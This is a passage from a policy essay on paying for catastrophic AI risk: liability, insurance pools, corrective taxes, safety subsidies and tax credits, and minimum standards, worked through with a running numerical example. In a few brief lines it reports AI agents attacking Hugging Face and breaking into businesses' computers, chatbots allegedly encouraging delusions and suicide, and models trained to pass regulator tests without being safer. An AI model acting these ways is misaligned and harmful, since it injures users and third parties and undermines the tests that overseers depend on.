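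Estimating N is the hardest part. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a system might cause a catastrophe and estimate, for each, the probability that the system is capable of it and the probability that it would do it if capable. The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the firm trained or released the system, without hindsight. Honest experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten. If the jury's figure is ten times too low, each award is $60 million, and the firm raises its effort from $60 million to only $63 million.

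American constitutional law is another obstacle to Weil's proposal. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be lawful. If a smaller accident did $10 million of harm, a punitive award of $600 million would be 60 times the compensation. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case. Weil's awards would cover possible future harm to the whole population, so his proposal probably needs new legislation, and even that might not survive a constitutional challenge.

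### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes making the other leading AI firms pay what a bankrupt one can't. He models the scheme on the funds that American insurance companies use to cover a failed insurer's customers. Each firm's share would depend on its riskiness, which a regulator could approximate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

Suppose five firms have $4 billion each and one of them causes the $10 billion accident. It pays everything it has, and the other four pay $1.5 billion each. Victims are fully compensated, but the careless firm still loses only $4 billion. It therefore has no more reason to take care than if the others paid nothing, and any improvement in safety has to come from its rivals.

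If the firm raised its effort from $60 million to the $78 million target, it would be about $6 million worse off, but its four rivals would save a combined $18 million in expected payments. The rivals could therefore profit by paying it to be more careful, sharing a safety method with it, or refusing to deal with it until it improved. But each rival would save only $4.5 million, so none would pay the $6 million alone. Friedman expects firms to agree jointly on safety practices and outside audits, and suggests an exemption from competition law to allow this.

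The formula for dividing the bill could undermine this. Computing power and revenue measure a firm's size, and neither falls when the firm tests its models more thoroughly. To reward care, the formula would have to include a measure of it, which brings back the difficulty of knowing which precautions work.

Friedman also considers starting the shared payments before the responsible firm goes bankrupt, because someone more reckless might acquire its staff and models if it collapsed. Early payments would reduce the firm's exposure and weaken its incentive to be safe, so he suggests making them a loan that the firm has to repay. The arrangement also depends on courts finding the firm liable, since otherwise there is no excess to share.

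### When insurance makes firms safer

A law could instead require the firm to insure against the full $10 billion. The effect on risk depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer that can inspect the firm's safety work charges a premium equal to the expected damages, which is about $20 million if the firm meets the target and $50 million if it spends only $60 million. Each precaution lowers the premium by as much as it lowers the expected harm, so the firm chooses the target even though it could not pay the damages itself.

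An insurer that cannot observe safety effort has to charge every firm the same premium. Suppose the policy makes the firm pay the first $500 million of any claim. Because the firm can then lose no more than that on a claim, it cuts its safety effort to $18 million, and the risk rises to 4%, eight times the risk without insurance. This is *moral hazard*, the tendency of insured people to take less care. The insurer would need a premium of about $380 million to break even, far more than the product earns, so firms that can show they are careful would have good reason to let an insurer inspect them.

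*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares these two effects across industries. Cristian Trout, who wrote it, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurer, though he reports that the company did not fund the research. He finds that insurers can add most to safety where the risk is a rare catastrophe that hurts people other than customers, because customers and ordinary lawsuits already discipline firms for routine faults. Insurers can inspect, set conditions, refuse cover and pay for safety research that benefits all their clients. But they may underprice risk to win business, or encourage clients to fill in checklists and hide information.

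Trout therefore recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophes, preferably from a single specialised insurer that the AI firms own together. Such a mutual would not need to cut prices to win customers and would gain directly from preventing accidents. He would bar a firm from using an insurer that it owns alone, since that would leave the risk with the firm. Harvard College (2026) reports that Weil's current position also includes required insurance, the amount of which would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

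Insurers still have to learn which precautions reduce the risk. *Operational Agency* (2026) expects AI insurers to tie premiums to specific safety practices, as cyber insurers do, but notes that cyber insurers have struggled to identify which security controls work best, even with increasingly detailed questionnaires. Cyber insurers can at least learn from thousands of claims, while an insurer of catastrophic AI risk would have none.

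### The nuclear pool

The best-known precedent for pooled catastrophe insurance is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because companies would not build nuclear plants without a limit on their liability. Each plant site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country owes up to about $158 million per reactor. With some 95 reactors, the two layers provide about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to compensate the remaining victims.

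This would cover the $10 billion accident in the running example, but copying it for AI would be difficult. Five developers would each have to promise about $3 billion to match the pool. They might also all need the money at once if their models shared a fault.

The Act is also better evidence that a pool can compensate victims than that it improves safety. An operator that causes an accident owes the pool the same amount per reactor as every other operator. The risk of losing its plant gives it a stronger reason to take care. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

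Peer pressure seems to have mattered too. After the accident, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors rate each plant and report poor results to the plant's executives in front of their peers. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees attributes much of the industry's later improvement to the fear that one more accident anywhere would ruin every operator. That supports Friedman's expectation that rivals will monitor one another, but nuclear operators mostly did not compete for customers and had few secrets to protect from each other. A licensing authority that could shut plants down also backed the inspectors.

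### What AI insurers offer

Insurers are extending cover for AI risks in some areas and withdrawing it in others. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had taken some visible position in 461 combinations. They claimed to cover the threat in 53% of these and excluded it in 20%. In the remaining 27%, an older policy might or might not apply. The paper treats the 53% as an upper limit because it relies mainly on public descriptions rather than contracts.

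Since 1 January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude harm from generative AI by adding standard clauses from Verisk, which writes model policies for the industry. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has filed a much broader exclusion. Under new policies, Armilla offers up to $25 million of AI liability cover, and AIUC offers up to $50 million, tied to an audit of the customer's system. Even AIUC's limit is only 0.5% of the harm in the running example.

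Leung and colleagues consider most AI threats insurable in principle. The one new exception is that thousands of businesses rely on a few developers' models, so a single fault could produce claims from all of them at once. No product in the study covers that combined loss. An insurer can survive independent accidents because only a few happen each year, but it can't rely on that if every client's system fails on the same day.

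### Evidence from other industries

Studies of pollution, medicine and driving show that liability can change how much care people take. The closest parallel to the judgment-proof problem is Akey and Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), which examines the effects of a 1998 Supreme Court decision that made it harder to hold some parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection raised their toxic emissions by 5% to 9% relative to subsidiaries the ruling did not affect. They invested less in pollution control and did not produce noticeably more, so emissions rose because they took less care. Firms may also restructure to avoid liability. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) estimated that this motive raised the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

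Evidence on whether malpractice liability makes medical care safer is mixed. Zabinski and Black (2022) studied five US states that capped some malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005 and found that preventable harm to hospital patients gradually rose relative to other states. But Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied military hospitals, where active-duty soldiers could not sue but their families could, and found that immunity from suits reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Some of what doctors do to avoid lawsuits evidently protects them more than their patients, and AI firms could likewise respond to liability with warnings and paperwork.

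Insurance reduced harm in one study and increased it in another. Michigan stopped using a state fund to pay for leaks from underground fuel tanks and left owners to buy private insurance, whose price depended on the tank's age and type. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) found that leaks fell by more than 20% because owners replaced risky tanks early. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), who compared American states from 1970 to 1998, found that wider car insurance led to more traffic deaths. The theory largely predicts this difference, because an insurer can check a tank's age and type more easily than it can observe how carefully someone drives on a particular day, even if it has the driver's record.

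Liability can also suppress useful products, sometimes by leading firms that did little wrong to stop supplying them. When the maker of a faulty jaw implant went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials. DuPont won most of the cases, but it and other suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Galasso and Luo (2022) found a large fall in new patents for implants that depended on those materials. An AI provider could similarly withdraw from medicine or other sensitive uses if it became the only solvent defendant when its customers' products failed.

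These studies all concern frequent, recorded accidents. They are good evidence that exposure affects safety effort, but they cannot show how a firm responds to the risk of a catastrophe that its executives have never seen and may not expect.

### The cases against AI firms

The largest group of American cases concerns conversations with ChatGPT. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate testing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the first eight suits are about deaths.

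The court will have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product, because strict product liability does not apply to services. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service. In an earlier case against Character.AI, another chatbot company, a federal judge let the design claims proceed in May 2025. National Law Review interprets that ruling as treating the chatbot as a product, but the parties settled before the court reached the merits. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open.

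AI companies may also invoke the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Recent social media litigation suggests that plaintiffs can get around both defenses by focusing on a product's design. In June 2026, a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube because their design features had harmed a child regardless of the content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects a higher court to overturn the verdict.

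Even if these defences fail, plaintiffs have to prove causation. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, OpenAI attributes the harm to his own "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In another case, a man killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge allowed separate suits over the two deaths to continue, partly because ChatGPT's role in each may differ. The decision was procedural, and the judge did not rule on whether OpenAI was responsible.

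The objection that misuse by others breaks the chain of responsibility has come up in the suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October 2026, it added that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

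OpenAI's argument has some merit, since nobody would hold a library liable for a poisoner's reading. But a rule that always excused the developer for criminal misuse would remove most of its exposure to some of the worst accidents. If criminals caused 80% of the harm in the running example, the rule would cut the firm's exposure from $10 billion to $2 billion. The firm would then spend $46 million on safety and leave a risk of 1%, five times the target. The criminals could not pay the other $8 billion. A more sensible rule would hold the developer liable if it could have foreseen the misuse and prevented it at reasonable cost, which is roughly how American courts treat other businesses whose carelessness helps a criminal.

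State governments are also suing OpenAI. Eight state attorneys general filed suit on 14 October 2026, following a similar suit by Florida in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states' main claim is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The complaints also mention the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Iowa brings a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. A state can sue without waiting for an individual victim to trace an injury to a particular model. But a firm can reduce its exposure to deception claims by promising less, without making its products safer.

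### New liability laws

The European Union has gone further than the US in making these claims easier to win. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on defective products, treats software as a product and imposes strict liability for defects. It applies to products that firms first place on the market from 9 December 2026.

Several of the directive's rules deal with causation. A court can order the firm to disclose evidence once the victim has made a plausible case, and must presume a defect if the firm refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the firm then has to disprove it. The firm's liability is not reduced if a third party's act contributed to the harm. A victim still has to show that the product was defective, so the directive would not make a developer pay for every crime that involved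 its chatbot.

A firm can escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. The firm's own ignorance is no excuse if others knew enough to find the defect. But if the whole industry neglects research on a danger, every firm may have the same defence, which weakens the incentive to do that research.

The directive also covers only part of the harm an AI accident could cause. Only individuals can claim, for death, injury, psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. The businesses whose computers AI agents broke into in 2026 would not have been able to claim under it. The directive doesn't require firms to carry insurance either. Member states may set up schemes to compensate victims when the liable firm is insolvent, but they don't have to.

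Member states have been slow to write these rules into national law. Only Hungary had done so by June 2026, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, and Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the previous rules, so both sets of rules will apply for some time, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI as products too, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

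A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who sued for negligence, for example by letting courts presume that a firm's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. According to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026), the European Commission withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, during a wider effort to cut regulation. Claims outside the product liability rules therefore depend on each country's law.

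American legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would define AI systems as products and let victims sue their developers in federal court. The RISE Act, from the same year, would protect developers from some suits over errors made when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers published enough about how their models work. A Rhode Island bill proposed strict liability for certain injuries to people who were not using the system. Since January 2026, California law has barred firms from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

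SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two state laws on catastrophic AI risk, leave enforcement to state officials and give victims no new right to sue. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues for relying mainly on liability because it acts directly on the harm firms impose on others. He disagrees with three other scholars who think liability should mainly fill gaps until regulators take over, since it has limited effect on the most dangerous systems. Shavell's older comparison of liability and regulation favours regulation where injurers can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape suit, and both conditions could hold for an AI catastrophe.

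## Taxes on risk and payments for safety

A firm pays liability only after an accident, and only up to the value of its assets. A tax can charge the firm for the risk in advance. A *corrective tax*, or Pigouvian tax (after the economist Arthur Pigou), equals the expected harm an activity causes to others.

In the running example, an accident does $9 billion of harm to outsiders, so each percentage point of remaining risk costs them $90 million in expectation. If the government taxes risk at that rate, the firm owes $180 million at the private level of safety. The firm's own expected loss is another $10 million per point, so it now faces the full expected harm. It spends $78 million on safety, which leaves a risk of 0.2% and a tax of $18 million, an amount that even a firm unable to pay for the accident could afford.

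Like full liability, the tax raises the firm's total cost to $98 million, so the firm drops a useful product that would earn it only $90 million. The government could prevent this by exempting the first 0.2 percentage points of risk. A firm at the target would then owe nothing and make about $10 million, while a firm above it would still pay $90 million for each extra point. But the exemption would also make it profitable to release some products that aren't worth their remaining risk. For example, a firm could profit from a system that earned $85 million, even if users valued it at only what they paid and it cost society $98 million.

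### What different taxes reward

To tax risk, a regulator has to estimate it. A consistent error does limited damage. The firm spends $91 million on safety if the estimate is always double the true risk, and $66 million if it is always half. The damage is greater if the firm can change the estimate without changing the risk. For example, if it can lower its tax by training a model to do well on the regulator's tests, it may spend money on raising test scores instead of on safety.

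The government could instead wait for an accident and charge the firm $9 billion. This gives the same incentive as strict liability and fails in the same cases, such as when the firm can't pay or nobody can trace the harm. But the state can collect even when each victim has lost too little to sue.

Avi-Yonah (2025), in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, proposes a tax on an AI program's income that depends on its scores on indices of harm. One index might measure how often the program makes things up, and another how much copyrighted material went into its training. He doubts that a legislature can classify AI risks once and for all, but regulators could revise the indices as the technology changed. The law would treat the program as a legal person, as it does a corporation, so that the program could be taxed separately from the rest of the company. The countries where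 the program's users live would collect the tax, because a company can easily move its servers.

Avi-Yonah models the indices on the environmental, social and governance ratings that investors use, which are a discouraging precedent. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) found an average correlation of only 0.54 between six agencies' ratings of the same companies. Another problem is that an index of frequent errors would reward firms for reducing those errors, which helps against catastrophes only if the same work prevents both.

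The proposal has two further weaknesses as a remedy for large accidents. An income tax cannot take more than the firm's income. In the running example, the firm makes $38 million at the private level, so even a 100% rate would charge it much less than the $180 million of expected harm to others. Avi-Yonah would also make a company fully liable for its AI program unless it put the program in a separate corporate shell, and he expects every company to do so to limit its liability, which would deliberately leave the program's legal owner judgment-proof.

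Computing power, electricity and revenue are easier to measure than harm. But *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) stresses that firms respond to whatever the government taxes. A tax on the electricity that data centres use encourages efficiency, while a tax on the capacity they reserve encourages steadier demand. Neither gives a developer a reason to test its models more carefully.

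A 20% tax on revenue would raise $18 million in the running example, as much as the corrective tax. But the firm would still spend $32 million on safety and leave a risk of 2%, because spending more would not lower its tax. A tax on computing power could increase the risk, since engineers need computing power to test and monitor models. If the tax made safety work 10% more expensive, the firm would cut its effort to $30 million and the risk would rise to 2.2%.

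| What the government taxes | How a firm can pay less | Safety effort in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk, at $90 million per point | Reduce the risk, or only the estimate | Rises to $78 million |
| Harm after an accident | Reduce the risk, hold few assets, or make harm hard to trace | Rises to $78 million if the firm can pay and judges the risk correctly |
| Income, at a rate tied to an index of errors | Reduce measured errors, or report less income | Depends on whether fewer errors mean fewer serious accidents |
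| Computing power | Train smaller or more efficient models, or train abroad | Unchanged, or slightly lower |
| Revenue | Sell less | Stays at $32 million |

These easily measured taxes can still be useful. If larger training runs are more dangerous, a tax on computing power reduces danger by making them smaller. Even if a tax doesn't change firms' behaviour, Faivre and Cen argue that it can compensate people who bear AI's costs and pay for oversight. Governments already have the staff and procedures to collect and audit taxes. In the US, Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority, whereas most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

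### When the firm and the regulator disagree

The corrective tax reaches the exact target only if the firm and the regulator agree about the danger. In the May 2026 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues argue that the two will often disagree, and that the regulator cannot observe what the firm believes.

In their model, a developer sells licences to households, and each additional user does some harm to everyone. Let u be the value of the system to a user, i the harm it does to that user, and N the number of households. The developer itself suffers a share χ of the harm that one household suffers (either 0 or 1 in the paper). Let D be the developer's estimate of the harm that each additional user does to each household, and S society's estimate, which is at least as high. The developer wants to sell if

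u − i ≥ χ·D

whereas society wants it to sell only if

u − i ≥ (N + χ)·S

A tax on realised harm makes the developer pay for the harm to all N households. But the developer expects a tax based on its own estimate, so the right-hand side of its condition becomes (N + χ)·D. It now accounts for the harm to every household but still underestimates the danger. In the running example, a firm that puts the starting risk at 2% when it is really 10% spends only $46 million (see the first section) and leaves a risk of 1%.

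A tax on expected harm uses the regulator's estimate instead, so the right-hand side becomes N·S + χ·D. Only the developer's own share still depends on its optimism. In the running example, the same optimistic firm would respond to a tax of $90 million per point by spending $77 million, which leaves a risk of 0.22%. Raising the rate to $98 million per point would bring the firm exactly to the target. But a firm that shares the regulator's view should pay only $90 million per point, so every firm would claim to share that view.

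An error of 0.02 percentage points is too small to justify abandoning the tax. The more serious failure in the model comes from the separate decision of how many people should try the system before its general release.

A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, but it also does more harm, because the testers' use affects other people. An optimistic developer expects good results more often than the regulator does, so it values a trial more and wants more testers. Suppose the chance of learning something is proportional to the square root of the number of testers. The best number of testers is then proportional to the square of the ratio of the information's later value to the expected loss from each tester now. A developer whose estimate of this ratio is twice the regulator's would want four times as many testers as the regulator would.

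The right tax on trials would have to include a charge for this difference in expectations, and the regulator doesn't know how large the difference is. It can set one rate per user for all developers, but a rate that suits a mildly optimistic developer is too low for a very optimistic one. The tax works again after the trial, when the regulator charges nothing if the system is worth releasing and takes all the revenue if it isn't.

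### Testing before release

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of users directly. In the first stage, the regulator permits a full release if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm to everyone. Otherwise, it allows a trial with the number of testers it considers best. Every developer would like more testers than that, so each recruits exactly the permitted number, and the regulator doesn't need to know what developers believe. In the second stage, the regulator uses the trial results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. If releases were irreversible, a trial would be pointless in this model, so the regulator would have to approve or forbid the system at the start.

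The policy also works when a developer could not pay for the harm it causes, because it does not rely on payments made after the harm occurs. A tax could achieve the same result if it took all the revenue of any developer that departed from the permitted number of users. Since such a tax is in effect a rule, the case against taxes applies only to those that charge a constant price per user.

The argument assumes that the regulator's beliefs are correct when it judges what is best for society, and that no developer is more worried than the regulator. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the policy will block useful systems, and a developer that knows better cannot overrule it by paying a tax. The argument also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, which fits misinformation better than a model that a single terrorist could misuse. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's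 restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real trial of this kind. A restricted release can show what trusted users discover, but less about what criminals would do with the model.

In the May 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues claim that the policy achieves the best possible outcome, but their model begins after the developer has designed the system. In the September 2024 version, the developer also chose how far to go beyond existing technology, and the researchers conceded that testing and approval do not correct this choice.

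Safety effort raises the same problem. Suppose the regulator in the running example can measure the risk perfectly and approves any system whose benefits exceed its expected harm. By then the firm has already paid for its safety work, so the regulator compares only the $140 million of benefits with the harm, and approves any risk up to 1.4%. The firm spends $39 million, just enough to pass. Expected harm then equals the benefits, leaving society $39 million worse off than if the system had never been built. The firm would spend $78 million if the regulator could commit in advance to reject anything riskier than 0.2%. But the regulator would have to be willing to reject finished systems whose benefits exceed their expected harm.

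### Paying for safety effort

The government can also pay firms for safety instead of charging them for risk. At the target in the running example, another dollar of safety effort saves society one dollar but saves the firm only ten cents. If the government pays the other 90 cents, the firm increases its safety effort to $78 million.

A 90% subsidy on all safety spending would cost about $70 million. If the government subsidized only spending above the private level of $32 million, the same incentive would cost $41 million. The $29 million difference would pay for work the firm would have done anyway.

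But the government cannot observe the private level. If it sets the baseline too low, it pays for more than it needs to. If it sets the baseline above $47 million, the firm ignores the offer and keeps spending $32 million. With a baseline just below $47 million, the subsidy costs about $28 million, the least that would persuade the firm to reach the target.

A corrective tax can stop the release of a useful product, as it did above, whereas a subsidy can make a harmful one profitable. If 90% of its safety spending were subsidised, the firm's own costs at the target would fall to about $10 million. It would then release any system that earned more than that, even though each release would still cost society $98 million. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, 2023) finds that, in a race, subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals can reduce safety.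 In Tsoy's model of the supply chain, the effect of a subsidy depends largely on whether the provider or the downstream firms receive it.

### Tax credits for safety research

Actual proposals offer much less than 90%. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a 25% credit for eight kinds of research, from protection against hackers to privacy and "Human-AI Collaboration". A company would have to publish its findings, subject to security redactions, and maintain a public risk management policy. The credit would expire after ten years. In the running example, a 25% credit would raise safety effort from $32 million to $38 million and cut the risk from 2% to 1.5%. This would reduce expected harm to outsiders by $45 million, for at most $9 million in public money.

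The credit's design could weaken it considerably. To qualify, a company must spend more than it did the previous year, but the two-page memo doesn't specify whether the credit covers all its spending or only the increase. If it covers everything, a company whose safety budget is growing anyway receives a quarter of the whole budget. If it covers only the increase, a company that spends an extra $1 million this year gets $250,000 now but may lose $250,000 next year because its baseline has risen. It gains only a year's use of the money, worth about $23,000 at 10% interest, so the real incentive would be closer to 2% than 25%. Under this version, a company could also alternate between spending $20 million and $60 million instead of spending $40 million every year, and collect $10 million every second year for the same total spending. A fixed baseline would avoid these problems, but it would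 become outdated as companies grew.

A 25% credit would also do little to encourage firms to develop methods that rivals can easily copy. The method from the first section costs $30 million to develop but saves its developer only $10 million. The developer would need $20 million in support to break even, and the credit would provide only $7.5 million. Publishing the method would spread its benefits, but the developer would first need a reason to do the research.

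In *Racing to Safety* (SMU Law Review, 2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a broader use of the tax code. They argue that American politicians resist safety rules because the rules seem to hold back US companies in a race with China, while tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable. They would offer a tax credit for safety research and incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. In a review of an earlier draft, the tax scholar Doron Narotzki describes an additional surcharge on companies that create preventable risks.

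Recapture is too small to work as a penalty for accidents. If the firm in the running example had to return its $41 million subsidy after an accident, its exposure would rise from $1 billion to $1.041 billion, and it would spend less than $1 million more on safety. Recapture would also give the firm another reason to hide an incident. A surcharge could be much larger, but the tax authority would have to decide which risks were preventable.

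The model for the research credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded American companies for developing drugs for rare diseases. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) argues that drug companies already had plenty of money and that the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. AI companies are in a similar position. Regulators have approved hundreds of orphan drugs since the Act passed, but it also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales, and its credit originally covered half the cost of clinical trials, so its record is weak evidence of what a 25% credit would do alone. Drug regulators also have an approval process that shows whether the research produced anything. Narotzki notes that safety research has no such endpoint, and that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would start with broad categories of verifiable spending and refine them later.

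### Paying for results

A government that pays for results needs to know less about what firms spend. Arbel suggests giving customers a tax credit, for example 10% of the price, when they use AI services with a safety certificate. If the firm in the running example could raise its prices by the full amount of the credit, a certificate would be worth $9 million to it. It would then accept a certificate that required a risk of 0.65%, but it would need a credit of about 31% to accept the target of 0.2%. The 10% credit would cost $9 million and spare outsiders about $121 million of expected harm. Foreign developers would also have to meet the standard for their American customers to receive the credit. The policy requires a certificate that tracks the risk of serious accidents, and nobody yet knows how to issue one.

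A prize suits a method that everyone can use once someone has found it. A firm that was sure to develop the $30 million method would need a prize of $20 million in addition to the $10 million that the method saves it. A firm with an even chance of success would need a prize of $50 million. The government pays nothing if everyone fails, but the firms then bear the whole loss. When the Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for private spaceflight, 26 teams spent more than $100 million pursuing it. Supporters of prizes count this as leverage, although much of that money paid for losing attempts.

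In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay for any product that meets a specification. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries. By 2020, three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had received one. Manufacturers already had some of these vaccines in late-stage development, so the commitment probably did more to increase supply than to produce new science. For AI, a government could promise to buy secure computing facilities or tools for monitoring agents. It could not easily promise to buy "an AI system that will never deceive its users", because it could not tell whether it had received one.

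Governments also buy AI systems, and Arbel proposes giving developers with good safety records priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. A large buyer can also demand inspections that ordinary customers can't. But a department that wanted fewer restrictions could use its purchasing power to reward a developer for removing them.

Arbel's least expensive idea is a presidential medal for AI safety. He points to a federal programme that recognises workplaces with good safety practices and whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. That comparison does not show how much the recognition achieved, since safe workplaces are the most likely to apply. A medal might still help a company recruit researchers who care about safety.

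### What the public gets for its money

Because safety research overlaps with ordinary product work, firms can claim a safety research credit for product work by relabelling it. Arbel replies that companies already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert modest safety subsidies would make no economic sense. This answers the fear that subsidies will speed up capability research, but it doesn't rule out relabelling, which requires no diversion. With a 25% credit, a company that reclassified $100 million of existing product work would collect $25 million without changing any of that work.

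There is evidence that firms relabel other expenses as research to get tax breaks. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a policy that cut taxes for companies whose research spending passed a threshold. They estimated that relabelled expenses made up about a quarter of the research spending these companies reported. The risk is greater for AI safety, because the boundary between safety research and other research is less clear and the budget for other research is much larger. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose outside attestation and audits to address this. A narrower list of qualifying work would also help, though it would exclude some useful research.

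Research credits seem to increase research. *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit*, from the Congressional Research Service, estimates that the general American credit raises research investment by 8.6% to 34.3%, compared with letting firms deduct the cost at once. The range is wide because studies differ on how strongly firms respond to a lower price. The estimates cover research of all kinds, so they suggest that a safety credit would have some effect, but they can't show whether the extra research would reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

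If 20 models a year each received the $41 million subsidy, the government would spend about $830 million. Raising that money through other taxes would discourage some work and investment. If the economy lost 30 cents for each dollar raised, that would add about $12 million to the cost of each subsidy, but the subsidy would reduce the total cost of releasing the model by $134 million. On these numbers, the cost to the budget is a weak objection to paying for safety that firms would not otherwise provide. A more serious objection is that taxpayers would be paying firms not to endanger them, whereas a corrective tax makes the firm pay.

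### Taxes and credits in force in late 2026

The United States appears to have no tax on the risk from AI systems and no tax credit reserved for AI safety in force in late 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation tried to get its 25% credit into the large budget bill of 2025, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The law Congress passed that July did not include it.

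AI companies can claim the general research tax credit, which *Research and development tax rules for AI companies* puts at up to 20% of qualifying spending above a base amount, or 14% under a simpler method. A 2025 law also lets companies deduct domestic research costs immediately instead of over five years. These rules can reduce the cost of safety research, but they do the same for research that makes models more powerful, so they give companies no reason to shift money between the two.

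OpenAI wants the Treasury to change how the general R&D credit treats rented computing power. The credit covers payments for computers only if someone else owns and operates them away from the company's premises. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* argues that reserving capacity in another firm's data centre should not count as owning it. The change may be sensible tax policy, but the benefit would go mostly to the research that uses the most computing power.

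American politicians have mainly proposed to tax AI companies' wealth or their data centres. Faivre and Cen describe a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund for workers and infrastructure, financed by technology firms. Virginia's legislators have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. A developer there could reduce its tax by using less power, but not by making its models safer.

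## Minimum standards and which firm they should bind

If a government cannot design a tax that falls as AI systems become safer, it can instead set a *minimum standard*, which is a legal floor on safety effort or a legal ceiling on remaining risk. If the law required $78 million of safety effort in the running example, the firm would comply, release its system and make about $10 million. The firm would drop the same system under full liability or a corrective tax, because it would also have to pay for the remaining risk.

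A standard gives the firm no reason to exceed the required level, so the regulator has to set that level correctly. The regulator also has to decide what to measure and, when several firms build a product in turn, which of them to bind.

### Effort, process and outcome

A rule on effort sets what a firm must put into safety. It might, for example, require a developer to reserve a tenth of its computing power for safety work. Such a rule is easy to write, but a firm can comply with it and still use those resources badly.

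Process rules require a firm to take specific steps, such as having outside experts test whether each new model could help someone build biological weapons. The test will take place, but the rule achieves little unless it also specifies what happens when a model fails. California's SB 53 is mostly a process rule, since it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

An outcome rule limits the result, for example by capping the chance of a serious accident at 0.2%. It lets the firm find the cheapest way to comply, and it comes closest to what society wants. But nobody can yet measure the probability of an AI catastrophe that precisely, so an outcome rule has to rely on a substitute, such as a test score.

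### When a weak floor makes products less safe

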